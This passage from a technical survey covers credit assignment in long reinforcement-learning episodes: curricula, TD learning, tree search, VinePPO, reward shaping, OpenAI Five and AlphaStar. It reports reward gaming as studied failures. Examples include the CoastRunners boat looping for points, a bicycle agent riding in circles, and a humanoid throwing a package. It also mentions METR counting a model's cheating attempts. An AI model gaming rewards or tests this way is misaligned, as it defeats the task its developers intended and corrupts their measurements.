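| Single problems only | 86.8 | 37.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 | 3.9 | 0.0 |
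| Chains of five only | 82.7 | 43.4 | 20.4 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Random mix of lengths | 82.8 | 12.7 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Curriculum up to four | 85.5 | 57.1 | 40.1 | 18.2 | 9.2 | 1.7 |
| Curriculum up to five | 86.0 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 18.8 | 9.8 | 2.2 |

Training only on chains of five failed, as expected when successes are so rare. The random mix did worse than no training, even though about two-fifths of it was single problems and chains of two. That run may have become unstable, so it is weak evidence against mixing lengths in general.

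The curriculum also helped on other tests. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, accuracy rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, compared with 6.9% after ordinary training on GSM8K. On a set of logic puzzles it rose from 23% to 47%, while ordinary training lowered it to 12%. Scores on tests of long documents rose by only about three percentage points, and accuracy on geometry problems fell slightly.

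Motwani and colleagues allowed the original model and the model trained with the curriculum 128 attempts at each chain of six to eight problems, and the trained model still solved more chains. This suggests that the training did more than make the model consistent at problems it could already solve occasionally, which is sometimes all that reinforcement learning does. If it had done only that, the original model should have caught up when given enough attempts.

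Long chains do not have to make up much of the training data. In another experiment, curricula with somewhat more short chains and fewer long ones reached about the same accuracy but required more computation.

### Why a curriculum needs fewer episodes

Motwani and colleagues support these results with a theoretical argument. Let $q_k$ be the probability of getting step $k$ right when all the earlier steps are right. The probability of completing all $T$ steps is then

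$$s_T = q_1 q_2 \cdots q_T$$

With only a final reward, the learner needs a number of episodes per update proportional to $1/s_T$ to keep the signal-to-noise ratio fixed. If every $q_k$ is 90%, $1/s_T$ is about 38,000 for 100 steps and 1.4 billion for 200.

A curriculum trains on the first step, then the first two, and so on. It moves on from step $k$ only when $q_k$ reaches $1-\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is small enough that

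$$(1-\varepsilon)^T \ge c, \qquad \text{or roughly} \qquad \varepsilon \approx \frac{\ln(1/c)}{T}$$

Here $c$ is the success rate the developer wants on the full task. At every stage, the model now reaches the new step with probability at least $c$, so it no longer depends on a lucky run through the earlier steps. As the model masters the new step, failures there become rare, and it needs about $1/\varepsilon$ episodes per update to keep learning from them. For $c = 50\%$, that is about 144 episodes per update for a 100-step task and 289 for a 200-step task. The total over all $T$ stages still grows as a power of $T$, as long as the gradient doesn't shrink too quickly near mastery.

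Motwani and colleagues show that rewarding every correct step in the full-length task leads to the same growth. A learner can therefore master a long task with one reward per episode if it starts with shorter episodes and works up. But a reward for finishing a chain of three steps provides the same information as a check after the third step of a longer chain. To build the chains, the researchers had to calculate every intermediate answer, so they already had what they needed to score each step. Their method saves the work of finding and scoring those answers in the model's response, but it still requires short versions of the task with results that someone can check. A developer could probably build these for coding by chaining small changes to one program. But in research, the next step is often unclear until the previous one is finished.

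The experiment didn't follow the theory closely. To reach a 50% success rate on chains of five, the model should be about 87% reliable on each new step before it moves on. But every stage lasted 200 training steps, and by the end of the second stage the model solved 56% of chains of two, which implies a reliability of about 65% on the second problem. The theory also assumes that each step depends partly on its own parameters, which training on earlier steps can't improve. Five lengths are too few to confirm how the amount of training needed grows with $T$.

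### Whether long tasks require long training episodes

The experiment provides some evidence that the model needed practice at combining steps, but little or none at the full length. Accuracy on chains of five problems rose from 3.6% to 9.2% before the model had trained on any chain that long, and the final stage added only 0.6 points. Training on single problems hardly helped with long chains. However, going from four problems to five is a small extension.

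Sinha and colleagues tested much longer tasks by asking models to add up a long list of numbers in one response. GPT-5 could handle 2,176 additions with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If its error rate were constant, GPT-5 would be making about one mistake in 9,750 steps. DeepSeek-R1 managed over 100 additions, while DeepSeek-V3, a related model that had to answer without writing out its reasoning, managed no more than six.

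Final rewards on mathematics problems may therefore have taught R1 something that carried over to long sums. But some of the difference comes from R1 being able to write out its work, which also helped models without such training. The comparison also isn't evidence that training on short episodes is enough, because R1's training episodes were long in tokens. A model that writes 23,000 tokens on one competition problem has had plenty of practice at long responses.

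### What METR's time horizons can show

METR's time horizon measures something closer to real work. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, then fits a curve that predicts an AI agent's success rate from how long the people take. The 50% time horizon is how long a task takes people when the agent has an even chance of completing it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) contains METR's newest measurements, published in November 2026. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

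That rate is about a tenfold increase each year. If the formula from Sinha and colleagues applied, the error rate per step would also have to fall tenfold each year. Developers could achieve this by training on short tasks, but the same trend could come from better error repair, training on longer episodes, a larger pretrained model or a better harness. METR measures what finished models can do, so we can't tell from its results which of these caused the trend.

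Time horizons are measured by how long tasks take people, so they don't give the number of moves in an agent's episode. METR notes that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions and often write code in one go. A task that takes a person a week could therefore be a much shorter episode for an agent.

*METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* links the pace of growth to spending on reinforcement learning, and predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizable share of computing budgets. The November figures show no slowdown yet, but the predicted period does not end for another year. Even a slowdown within that period would not show how long the training episodes were.

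The horizons are uncertain, too. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) estimated a horizon of 11.3 hours if attempts in which the model cheated counted as failures, 71 hours if they were excluded, and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. The growth rate seems more reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the assumptions about how long people take to complete the tasks and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. It also found that systematic errors in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

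METR's new tests also included work that depends on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff did not find any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Scoring an argument is not a long task, so length is unlikely to explain that weakness. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success can't be checked automatically, even if the episode is short.

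## Value estimates and tree search: a target for every move

A curriculum makes the final reward arrive more often, and a learner can also get more out of each one by learning to predict it. If White knew its chance of winning from every position, the bishop blunder would show up immediately as a fall from 55% to 10%. The environment would still reward only the last move, but the learner's own predictions would provide signals for the earlier moves.

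### Temporal-difference learning

Temporal-difference (TD) learning trains each prediction on the next one. After a move from position $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$, the learner calculates the TD residual

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward for the move and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which is 1 in the examples below. A positive residual means the move turned out better than $V(s_t)$ predicted. The learner adds a fraction $\alpha$ of the residual to $V(s_t)$.

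Suppose a player practises an endgame that always passes through the same five positions and ends in a win, worth 1. All five values start at 0, and $\alpha$ is ½.

| After game | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Position 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
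| 5 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.97 |

In the first game only position 5 changes, because every other position leads to one whose value is still 0. The effect of the win then moves back one position per game, so it would take 1,000 games to reach the start of a 1,000-move chain. Training on the game's result instead would raise all five values to 0.50 after one game.

TD learning has an advantage over training on the result when different games pass through the same position. Suppose a new line of play leads to position 4, and the player then loses through an unrelated mistake. Training on the result would count the new line as a failure. TD learning gives the new line a target of 0.81, which reflects all the earlier games from position 4. Training a value estimate on a later estimate is called bootstrapping.

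### Generalized advantage estimation

To improve its policy, the learner needs advantages. If the values are exact, the residual of a move averages to its advantage, so it can replace the result of the game as that move's multiplier. If the values are wrong, so is the multiplier. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, reduce this dependence by adding the later residuals with shrinking weights:

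$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The developer chooses $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The table shows the formula applied to five positions from the game White lost. White gives up the bishop in position 2.

| Position | Value before the move | Advantage, $\lambda = 0$ | Advantage, $\lambda = 0.5$ | Advantage, $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
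| 1 | 0.50 | +0.05 | −0.18 | −0.50 |
| 2 (blunder) | 0.55 | −0.45 | −0.47 | −0.55 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0 | −0.04 | −0.10 |
| 4 | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.10 |
| 5 | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

With $\lambda = 0$, the blunder gets almost all the blame. With $\lambda = 1$, the residuals add up to the final result minus the value before the move, as in REINFORCE with a baseline. The sound first move then gets −0.50 because of the blunder that followed it.

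Now suppose the learner does not yet know what the bishop was worth and values position 3 at 0.50. With $\lambda = 0$, the blunder gets only −0.05 and the harmless move after it gets −0.40. With $\lambda = 1$, the blunder still gets −0.55. A low $\lambda$ gives estimates with little noise, but they are biased wherever the values are wrong. Estimates with $\lambda = 1$ are right on average but noisy. Schulman and colleagues consider bias the more serious problem because more data reduces noise, whereas a biased learner may settle on a poor policy however much data it has.

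Choosing $\lambda$ is harder in long episodes. With $\lambda = 0.95$, a residual 100 moves later has a weight of 0.6%, so the final result affects the credit given to early moves almost entirely through the value estimates in between.

### How errors build up along the chain

Every link in that chain can add an error. If each estimate is 0.001 too high relative to the next one, the learner overrates the first position of a 1,000-move game by 1, the whole difference between a loss and a win. Random errors of that size would mostly cancel, leaving a total of about 0.03, but the errors are often not random. Q-learning, a common form of TD learning, trains on the value of the next move that the network rates highest, and a move often ranks highest because the network overrates it.

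In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested whether more data solves the problem. They trained on recorded episodes totalling up to a billion steps per task, 1,000 times the usual amount. Their four tasks were simulated robotics problems: moving eight cubes, solving two sizes of a button puzzle, and walking a humanoid through a giant maze. All four standard methods they tried failed completely with the cubes, and performance often levelled off far below 100%. A network 35 times larger helped on some tasks, but not enough to master them.

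To isolate the cause, Park and colleagues built a combination lock with 256 to 4,096 states. In each state, one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. The data covered every state evenly, so the learner did not have to explore. They trained one Q-learning network on the value estimate one step ahead, and another on the next 64 rewards plus the value estimate 64 steps ahead. In the longest lock, the first network needs a chain of 4,096 estimates and the second needs only 64.

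The one-step network got worse faster than the other as the locks got longer. Both networks matched their own training targets about equally well, but the one-step network's estimates were much further from the true values, and its errors grew with distance from the end. Training error alone would not have revealed this. The lock gave a reward of −1 at every step before the goal, whether the action was right or wrong, so frequent rewards did not prevent the errors.

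On the robotics tasks, looking several steps ahead often improved results substantially without any change to the network. Splitting the policy in two also helped, with one part choosing a nearby subgoal and the other choosing the actions to reach it. It even helped a method that only imitates the recorded behaviour and has no value estimates, so bootstrapping errors are not the only difficulty with long tasks. SHARSA, which combines both changes, was the only method to make real progress on all four tasks, though it did not master them all. These changes shortened the chain between the reward and the early moves without adding any rewards, but they assume that the recorded moves within each short segment were nearly the best available.

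### AlphaZero's loop

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, avoids the long chain by training its value estimates directly on the results of games, and it gets guidance for single moves from search. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a single network that takes a position and returns a probability for every move and a value between −1 (a loss) and 1 (a win).

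Before each move in training, Monte Carlo tree search runs 800 simulations from the current position. Each simulation follows a line of play through the positions already in the search tree, adds one new position, and takes the network's value for it. The search then averages that value into every position along the line. At each branch, the simulation follows the move $c$ with the highest score. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives the formula for KataGo, an open-source Go program built on the same design:

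$$V(c) + k\,P(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N(c)}$$

$V(c)$ is the average value found after move $c$, $P(c)$ is the network's probability for the move, $N(c)$ is the number of simulations that have tried it, and $N$ is the number that have tried any move from this position. The constant $k$ sets how much the search explores. A promising move that the search has rarely tried gets a high score, which falls with more visits unless the move's results stay good.

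The visit counts then become the policy's training target. Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the search visits them 120, 600 and 80 times. The target is 15%, 75% and 10%, so training makes the second move much likelier. AlphaZero plays a move chosen in proportion to the visits, and when the game ends, every position in it receives the result as its value target. Leaving out a term that keeps the weights small, the network minimises

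$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$$

where $z$ is the result, $v$ the predicted value, $\pi_a$ the share of visits to move $a$, and $p_a$ the network's probability for it. The better network makes the next search stronger, which produces better targets.

AlphaZero played 44 million chess games in nine hours of training. At the usual 80 moves per game, this gave 44 million game results and about 3.5 billion move targets, which took nearly 3 trillion simulations to produce. AlphaZero lost no games in a 100-game match against Stockfish, then the champion chess program. For Go, Silver and colleagues report 21 million games in 34 hours, while DeepMind's *AlphaZero*, an article on the finished system, gives the training time as 13 days.

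Silver and colleagues list several programs before AlphaZero that learned chess from final results, using TD learning to evaluate positions. One of them, Meep, beat human international masters in 13 of 15 games. These programs all used alpha-beta search, which assumes the best reply at every point, so a single badly overrated position can determine the result of the search. AlphaZero's search averages the evaluations of many positions, and Silver and colleagues argue that the network's errors therefore tend to cancel.

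### More information from the same result

According to Wu, AlphaZero has too little data to train its value estimates well, because each game gives only "one noisy binary result", while every move gets its own policy target. KataGo therefore searches thoroughly on only a quarter of its turns and much more quickly on the rest, so it finishes more games with the same computation. Without this change, KataGo would need about 1.37 times as much training to reach the same strength.

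A larger speedup came from training the network to make two extra predictions, the final score and the owner of each point on the board. If a player loses because it misjudged one corner, the result alone doesn't show where the mistake was, but the map of final territory shows an error only in that corner. Without these predictions, training would take about 1.65 times as long. The estimates are rough because they come from runs of about two days, but the benefit lasted until the program was about as strong as a human professional. With all its improvements, KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, using about a fiftieth of the computation.

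KataGo's extra information all arrives at the end of the game. It has no more signals per game than AlphaZero, but each one includes much more information because it records who owns each of up to 361 points, though neighbouring points usually go to the same player. Wu suggests predicting the smaller events whenever an outcome is a combination of them. A coding agent could predict the result of each test instead of only whether they all pass. Unlike a reward for each passed test, these predictions would not change what the agent is trying to achieve.

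### A better label for each move

In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Jang explains how tree search avoids the problem in his example of 30,000 moves with only one worth learning. He says it is "not trying to do credit assignment on wins". It finds a better move for each position and trains the policy to choose it, even in a game the program went on to lose.

The argument applies to the policy but not to the value estimates. AlphaZero still labels every position in a lost game as a loss, including the good ones before the blunder, and it relies on millions of games to average out these labeling errors. Jang stresses that search improves a move only if the value estimates are accurate. If programs in training always resign lost games early, for example, they may lose the ability to evaluate positions near the end. The search then uses inaccurate values and can recommend worse moves than the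 policy alone would. He suggests playing about 10% of games to the end to prevent this.

Accurate values are easiest to learn near the end of a game, when the winner is almost certain, and search uses them to estimate the values of harder positions in the middle. For games like StarCraft, where a program can't copy the game and search ahead, Jang describes training a policy to beat one fixed opponent and using its moves as the labels instead. But that policy has to learn from wins and losses by ordinary reinforcement learning, so training it still involves the credit assignment problem.

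### Why language is harder to search

A Go player has at most 361 places to put a stone, but a language model often chooses from 100,000 tokens or more, so 800 simulations could not try every possible next token. Developers therefore search over longer pieces of text. *DeepSearch*, a method for training on mathematics problems, uses pieces of 256 tokens, which allows 64 pieces in an answer of 16,384 tokens. *DeepSearch* (2025) reports that longer pieces made the search less likely to find correct solutions.

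With longer pieces, however, the model almost never writes the same one twice. Jang points out that the visit count $N(c)$ is then of little use to the search, because nearly every branch has one visit or none. Two branches may also contain the same idea in different words, and the search will explore both. In Go, different orders of moves can lead to the same position and share one evaluation, but a language model has only one route to each state.

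Simulation also takes far more computation in coding than in chess. AlphaZero's 800 simulations for a chess move took 40 milliseconds. If a coding agent simulated 800 possible turns before each of the 64 turns in an average bug fix, it would generate about 105 million tokens instead of 131,000. Each simulated command would also need its own copy of the files and running programs. Zhang warns that giving a model the earlier text again does not restore the environment. If the outcome depends on something missing from the text, a learner may be unable to tell from the text, actions and results whether an action helped or did harm.

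*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an attempt to use tree search while developing R1. The model divided its answers into marked reasoning steps, and a search guided by a pretrained value model looked for solutions. DeepSeek then trained both models on those solutions and repeated the process. To keep the search manageable, the developers limited how far it could extend each branch, but this could leave the model stuck on mediocre solutions. Training a value model accurate enough to judge single steps was also hard, so the loop that had worked for AlphaGo did not keep improving the model. Search could still improve a finished model's answers, and DeepSeek cautioned that its failed attempt did not prove the approach unworkable.

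Tree search has since had two main uses in language models. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) describes systems that search while answering a question and others that use search to produce training examples. There is still limited evidence that tree search trains better models than simpler methods do. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (November 2026) notes that training with tree search can still bring only modest gains over methods like GRPO. It replaces the visit count with a learned estimate of how often the search has tried similar reasoning. This improved results on mathematics with tools and on search tasks, but the comparison was with other forms of tree search. Jang thinks looking ahead may yet return in another form, and that it suits mathematics, where a reasoner can back up and try another path, better than tasks like business negotiation.

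### VinePPO: sampling the value instead of predicting it

A language model can estimate values without a value network or a search tree. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, stop a written solution after each reasoning step, have the model finish it several times from there, and count how often the answer is correct:

$$\hat V(s_t) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k$$

$R_k$ is 1 if continuation $k$ reaches the right answer and 0 otherwise, and $K$ is usually 9. If five of nine continuations succeed before a step and eight of nine after it, the step's advantage is 8/9 − 5/9, or 0.33, and every token in the step receives it. The rest of training follows PPO. The continuations serve only to estimate values.

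With nine samples and a true value of 0.5, the estimate has a standard error of 0.17, so a step that raises the chance of success by ten percentage points will often appear useless or even harmful. But the estimate is right on average, and the errors cancel over many attempts. Accuracy improved as the number of samples, $K$, rose from 1 to 3 to 9.

Kazemnejad and colleagues also checked how accurately PPO's value network estimated the value of each step. They used 256 continuations from a step to closely approximate its true value. When they sampled five possible next steps from the same point, the network picked the best one barely more often than chance for most of training. Yet it looked well trained by the usual measure, explaining 70% to 90% of the variation in results. This is probably because a network can predict results well by identifying easy problems, even if it can't rank the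 possible steps in a solution.

Kazemnejad and colleagues found that the network's errors grew as a solution went on. They suggest that early steps resemble ones the network has memorised, while later steps are more varied. The growing errors count against Emadi's proposal that signal decay caused this failure, because decay would make early steps the hardest to judge. Emadi's claim that VinePPO succeeds by shortening the distance between a step and the outcome is also doubtful, because each continuation runs to the end of the solution, and later steps can still hide the effect of an early one.

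VinePPO was more accurate than PPO, GRPO and the other methods tested, with two models on two sets of mathematics problems. Each round of training took up to twice as long as PPO's for a model with 7 billion parameters, and up to five times as long for one with 1.1 billion. But VinePPO needed far fewer rounds, so it reached PPO's best accuracy in about two-thirds of the time PPO took with the larger model and one-third with the smaller. It also needs no value network, which takes up 112 gigabytes of memory in training for a 7-billion-parameter model.

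These solutions were short, however, and the amount of text needed rises steeply with length. With nine continuations from each turn of a 64-turn bug fix, judging one attempt takes about 38 million tokens. That is as much text as 288 more attempts, because each continuation covers half the episode on average. At 1,000 turns, it takes as much text as 4,500 more attempts, and each attempt is longer, so the total grows with the square of the number of turns. Sampling from only eight points in the bug fix would reduce the text to that of about 36 attempts, but would give only one signal for every eight turns.

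The method also requires returning to the middle of an episode. Developers can save a copy of a coding agent's files and processes before each turn, but they can't unsend an email or undo a laboratory experiment. Even for research done entirely on computers, nine continuations from the midpoint of a three-day project would take another 13½ days of computing.

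## Intermediate rewards written by hand

Sampling value estimates takes extra computation in every episode, but people often know in advance what progress looks like. For example, a chess player who wins a bishop without losing anything in return is probably doing well. A designer can use this knowledge through reward shaping, which adds rewards for signs of progress to the reward for the final result. The agent gets informative signals much earlier, but it may learn to collect these extra rewards instead of finishing the task.

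### Bonuses that cancel

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this problem. The designer assigns every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, as a rough measure of how promising it is. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives the usual reward plus

$$F = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. If $\gamma$ is 1, the agent gains when the potential rises and loses the same amount when it falls back. The theorem states that exactly the same policies are optimal with these bonuses as without them.

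To see why, add up the discounted bonuses over an episode of $T$ moves:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

In the sum of the bonuses, every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the designer sets the potential of every final state to zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The agent cannot influence the starting position, so the bonuses change every policy's return by the same amount and do not affect how the policies rank.

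In chess, the potential could be a tenth of White's material lead, counting a pawn as 1, a bishop as 3 and a queen as 9. Suppose that in the game White lost, White captured a pawn at move 12 and gave away the bishop at move 23. Material doesn't change on any other move, and there is no discounting.

| Move | White's lead afterwards | Potential afterwards | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12: White wins a pawn | +1 | 0.1 | +0.1 |
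| 23: White gives up the bishop | −2 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| 40: White loses the game | Game over | 0 | +0.2 |
| Total | | | 0 |

The blunder brings an immediate penalty, but the game as a whole still scores 0. The losing move earns a bonus of +0.2 because the theorem requires a final adjustment. Without it, a player who gives up a queen to force checkmate would score 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, while a player who wins a queen but only draws would score 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4, so the agent would learn to hoard pieces. With the adjustment, the two games score 1 and 0.5, which match their actual results.

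*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows that a bonus of any other form may make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows more about the task. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that the guarantee still holds if the potential changes during training, so a designer can keep improving the potential.

### What the theorem does not promise

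The theorem does not cover how quickly an agent finds the best policy. If the designer mistakenly used the negative of White's material lead, the best policy would be the same, but the agent would receive a penalty for every capture and would have to learn to disregard it. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with these bonuses makes the same updates as an agent without them whose initial estimates of $Q(s,a)$ include the potential. The potential therefore acts as a first guess at those values, and the agent needs time to correct a bad one.

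The ideal guess is the value of each state under the best policy. In slides on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) points out that every state would then have an optimal value of zero, which would make learning easy. But a designer who already knew each state's value under the best policy would have little need to train an agent.

How much the bonuses help also depends on the learning algorithm. GRPO uses only the total reward of each rollout. All rollouts of a task start from the same state, so without discounting the bonuses add the same constant to every total. Subtracting the group's mean removes this constant, which leaves the update the same as without shaping. In REINFORCE with reward-to-go, the bonuses from move $t$ onward add up to $-\Phi(s_t)$, so the potential acts as a baseline. Shaping can do more for a learner that bootstraps, because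 losing the bishop affects the residual for that move even before the value estimates reflect what a bishop is worth.

*HarnessMDP* (2026), which trains a controller for the harness around a language model, proves a version of the theorem for episodes of limited length. Its experiments set every potential to zero and use only the final score.

### The bicycle and the boat

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, earning rewards on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal.

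Klassen's slides illustrate the problem with a short row of positions leading to a goal worth 100, where every move has a reward of −1. If the designer adds 3 for each move towards the goal, a step forward earns 2 and a step back earns −1, so the agent can step forward and back forever, gaining 1 each time. A potential that rises by 3 per position would also subtract 3 for each step back. Stepping forward and back would then earn −2 in total, the same as with no bonus.

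OpenAI reported a similar failure in *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). It trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored 20% more on average than human players without needing to finish the race, even though it kept catching fire and crashing into other boats.

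The points for hitting targets came from the game's own score, and OpenAI had only assumed that a high score meant finishing the race. DeepMind (2020) therefore explains only part of the problem when it describes the targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it was not potential-based. Potential-based points would have cancelled out by the end of the race, so the agent would have had no reason to finish unless the designer also added a reward for finishing.

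### What OpenAI Five earned besides winning

OpenAI Five is the main example of hand-written rewards in very long episodes. Its designers rewarded 20 kinds of event besides winning, including these:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5, depending on the tower |
| Recovering from no health to full health | 2 |
| Death of the agent's own hero | −1 |
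| Gaining 100 units of gold | 0.6 |
| Gaining 100 units of experience | 0.2 |
| Each second in the wrong part of the map early on | −0.15 |

Berner and colleagues wrote the list of rewards at the start of the project from their own knowledge of the game and changed it little afterwards. They modelled it loosely on potential-based shaping but say that its guarantees don't apply. The health reward resembles a potential because a hero that loses health also loses the reward, whereas a hero that spends or loses gold keeps the reward for it.

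A barracks is worth more than a win in this table, so the designers adjusted the rewards in three ways. They subtracted the opposing team's average reward, so a team gained nothing if both sides collected gold at the same rate. Heroes grow stronger during a game and earn rewards faster, so the designers multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for every ten minutes played. A barracks destroyed after 40 minutes was worth 0.78. Early in training, each of the five heroes received mostly the rewards for its own actions, which reduced noise. By the end of training, the team shared all rewards equally.

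### How discounting limits the horizon

The reward for winning also had to influence moves made much earlier. Berner and colleagues measure how far ahead the agent looks by its discount horizon, which is the time per action, 0.133 seconds, divided by $1-\gamma$. A reward that far in the future counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. With $\gamma = 0.9993$, the horizon is about 180 seconds. OpenAI Five's horizon grew from 60 to 840 seconds during training. The table shows how much the result of a 45-minute game counts at the first move.

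| Discount horizon | Actions | Weight of the result at the first move |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 450 | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| 180 seconds | 1,350 | 0.00003% |
| 840 seconds | 6,300 | 4% |
| 1 hour | 27,000 | 47% |

With a horizon of 180 seconds, the intermediate rewards helped the agent learn to win, but they were also practically its only objective in the first half of the game. A designer who discounts this heavily has to provide rewards along the way, because of the choice of $\gamma$ as well as the length of the game.

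Berner and colleagues also continued training a skilled agent, originally trained with the 180-second horizon, using longer horizons. Its win rate against the original agent kept rising as the horizon grew, up to the longest they tried, 6 to 12 minutes, though the gains shrank. The agent could therefore learn from rewards thousands of actions away.

### Winning as the only reward

In a small-scale experiment, Berner and colleagues removed all the intermediate rewards and lengthened the discount horizon to an hour. They rated the agents on a scale where random play scores 0, a simple scripted program about 100, and the version that beat the world champions 254. A difference of 8.3 points means the stronger player wins about 80% of the time. The agent trained only on wins and losses reached 155 and consistently beat the scripted program. It needed far more games than the agent with intermediate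 rewards, and it played the opening worse than the later stages.

This is good evidence that a single reward can teach an agent something useful over roughly 20,000 actions. It doesn't show that the agent would eventually have beaten the champions, because 155 is far below 254. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the extra rewards, because the two agents had different horizons and a longer horizon adds noise. Shaping wasn't strictly necessary to reach the agent's level, but it saved computation. That saving may have made the project feasible, because the full training run took ten months.

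### AlphaStar's human examples

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, received a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, without discounting, and nothing for gathering resources or destroying enemy units. A game lasts about ten minutes and involves thousands of actions. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) report in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of human players.

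The other signals came from human games. AlphaStar first learned to imitate players from 971,000 recorded games. During reinforcement learning, it received a penalty whenever its move probabilities differed from those of the imitation policy. Vinyals and colleagues also sampled strategies from human games and rewarded AlphaStar for following them, for example by constructing the same first 20 buildings and units in a similar order. Each type of strategy reward was active only a quarter of the time.

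These signals were tested on one map, with a limit of 10 billion steps. On the rating scale used below, a player that does nothing scores 0 and the game's "very easy" computer opponent scores 418.

| Training | Rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Imitation alone | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for departing from the imitation policy | 1,400 |
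| The same, with human strategies to follow as well | 1,540 |

Here the result alone was far from enough within the limit. Vinyals and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to exploration. An agent that acts at random is very unlikely to carry out the thousands of steps needed to build air units and use them well, and building them but using them badly makes its results worse. The result may also be more informative for beginners in Dota 2, because computer-controlled soldiers attack the enemy base even if the players do nothing useful. In StarCraft II, two incompetent players may both fail to destroy the other's buildings.

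The human data was therefore close to essential at this scale, but this doesn't show that hand-written rewards were needed. The strategy rewards accounted for only the last 140 points, and some of that gain may come from telling the agent which strategy to aim for. The penalty, which added 380 points, gives the agent a signal at every move, but that signal measures similarity to human play rather than progress towards a win.

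### Reward functions written by language models

OpenAI Five's designers wrote its intermediate rewards using their own knowledge of the game. A language model can now write such rewards as code. Eureka, an early system, asks a language model for several reward functions, trains an agent with each, and has the model revise the best one. According to *Tutorial on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Networks* (2025), Eureka's rewards outperformed human-designed ones on 24 of 29 tasks. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that Eureka's rewards are not potential-based, so a mistake by the language model can change which policy is best.

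Training can also go wrong when the agent completes the task. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated humanoid the task of walking to a package and pushing it gently to a target. With Eureka's reward, the humanoid threw the package. Eureka revises its reward code using only numerical scores, so Lee and colleagues had a model revise the reward using videos of the agent. The humanoid then pushed the package as instructed. A single reward for delivery would not have prevented the throwing either, because a thrown package still reaches the target.

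In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared rewards written by a language model with a final reward alone. In their DoorKey task, an agent in a small grid must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a reward function. After short trial runs, it received the results and warnings about likely faults, and could revise the function up to three times. Common faults included a bonus that the agent could collect at every step without finishing the task, and code that misread information from the game.

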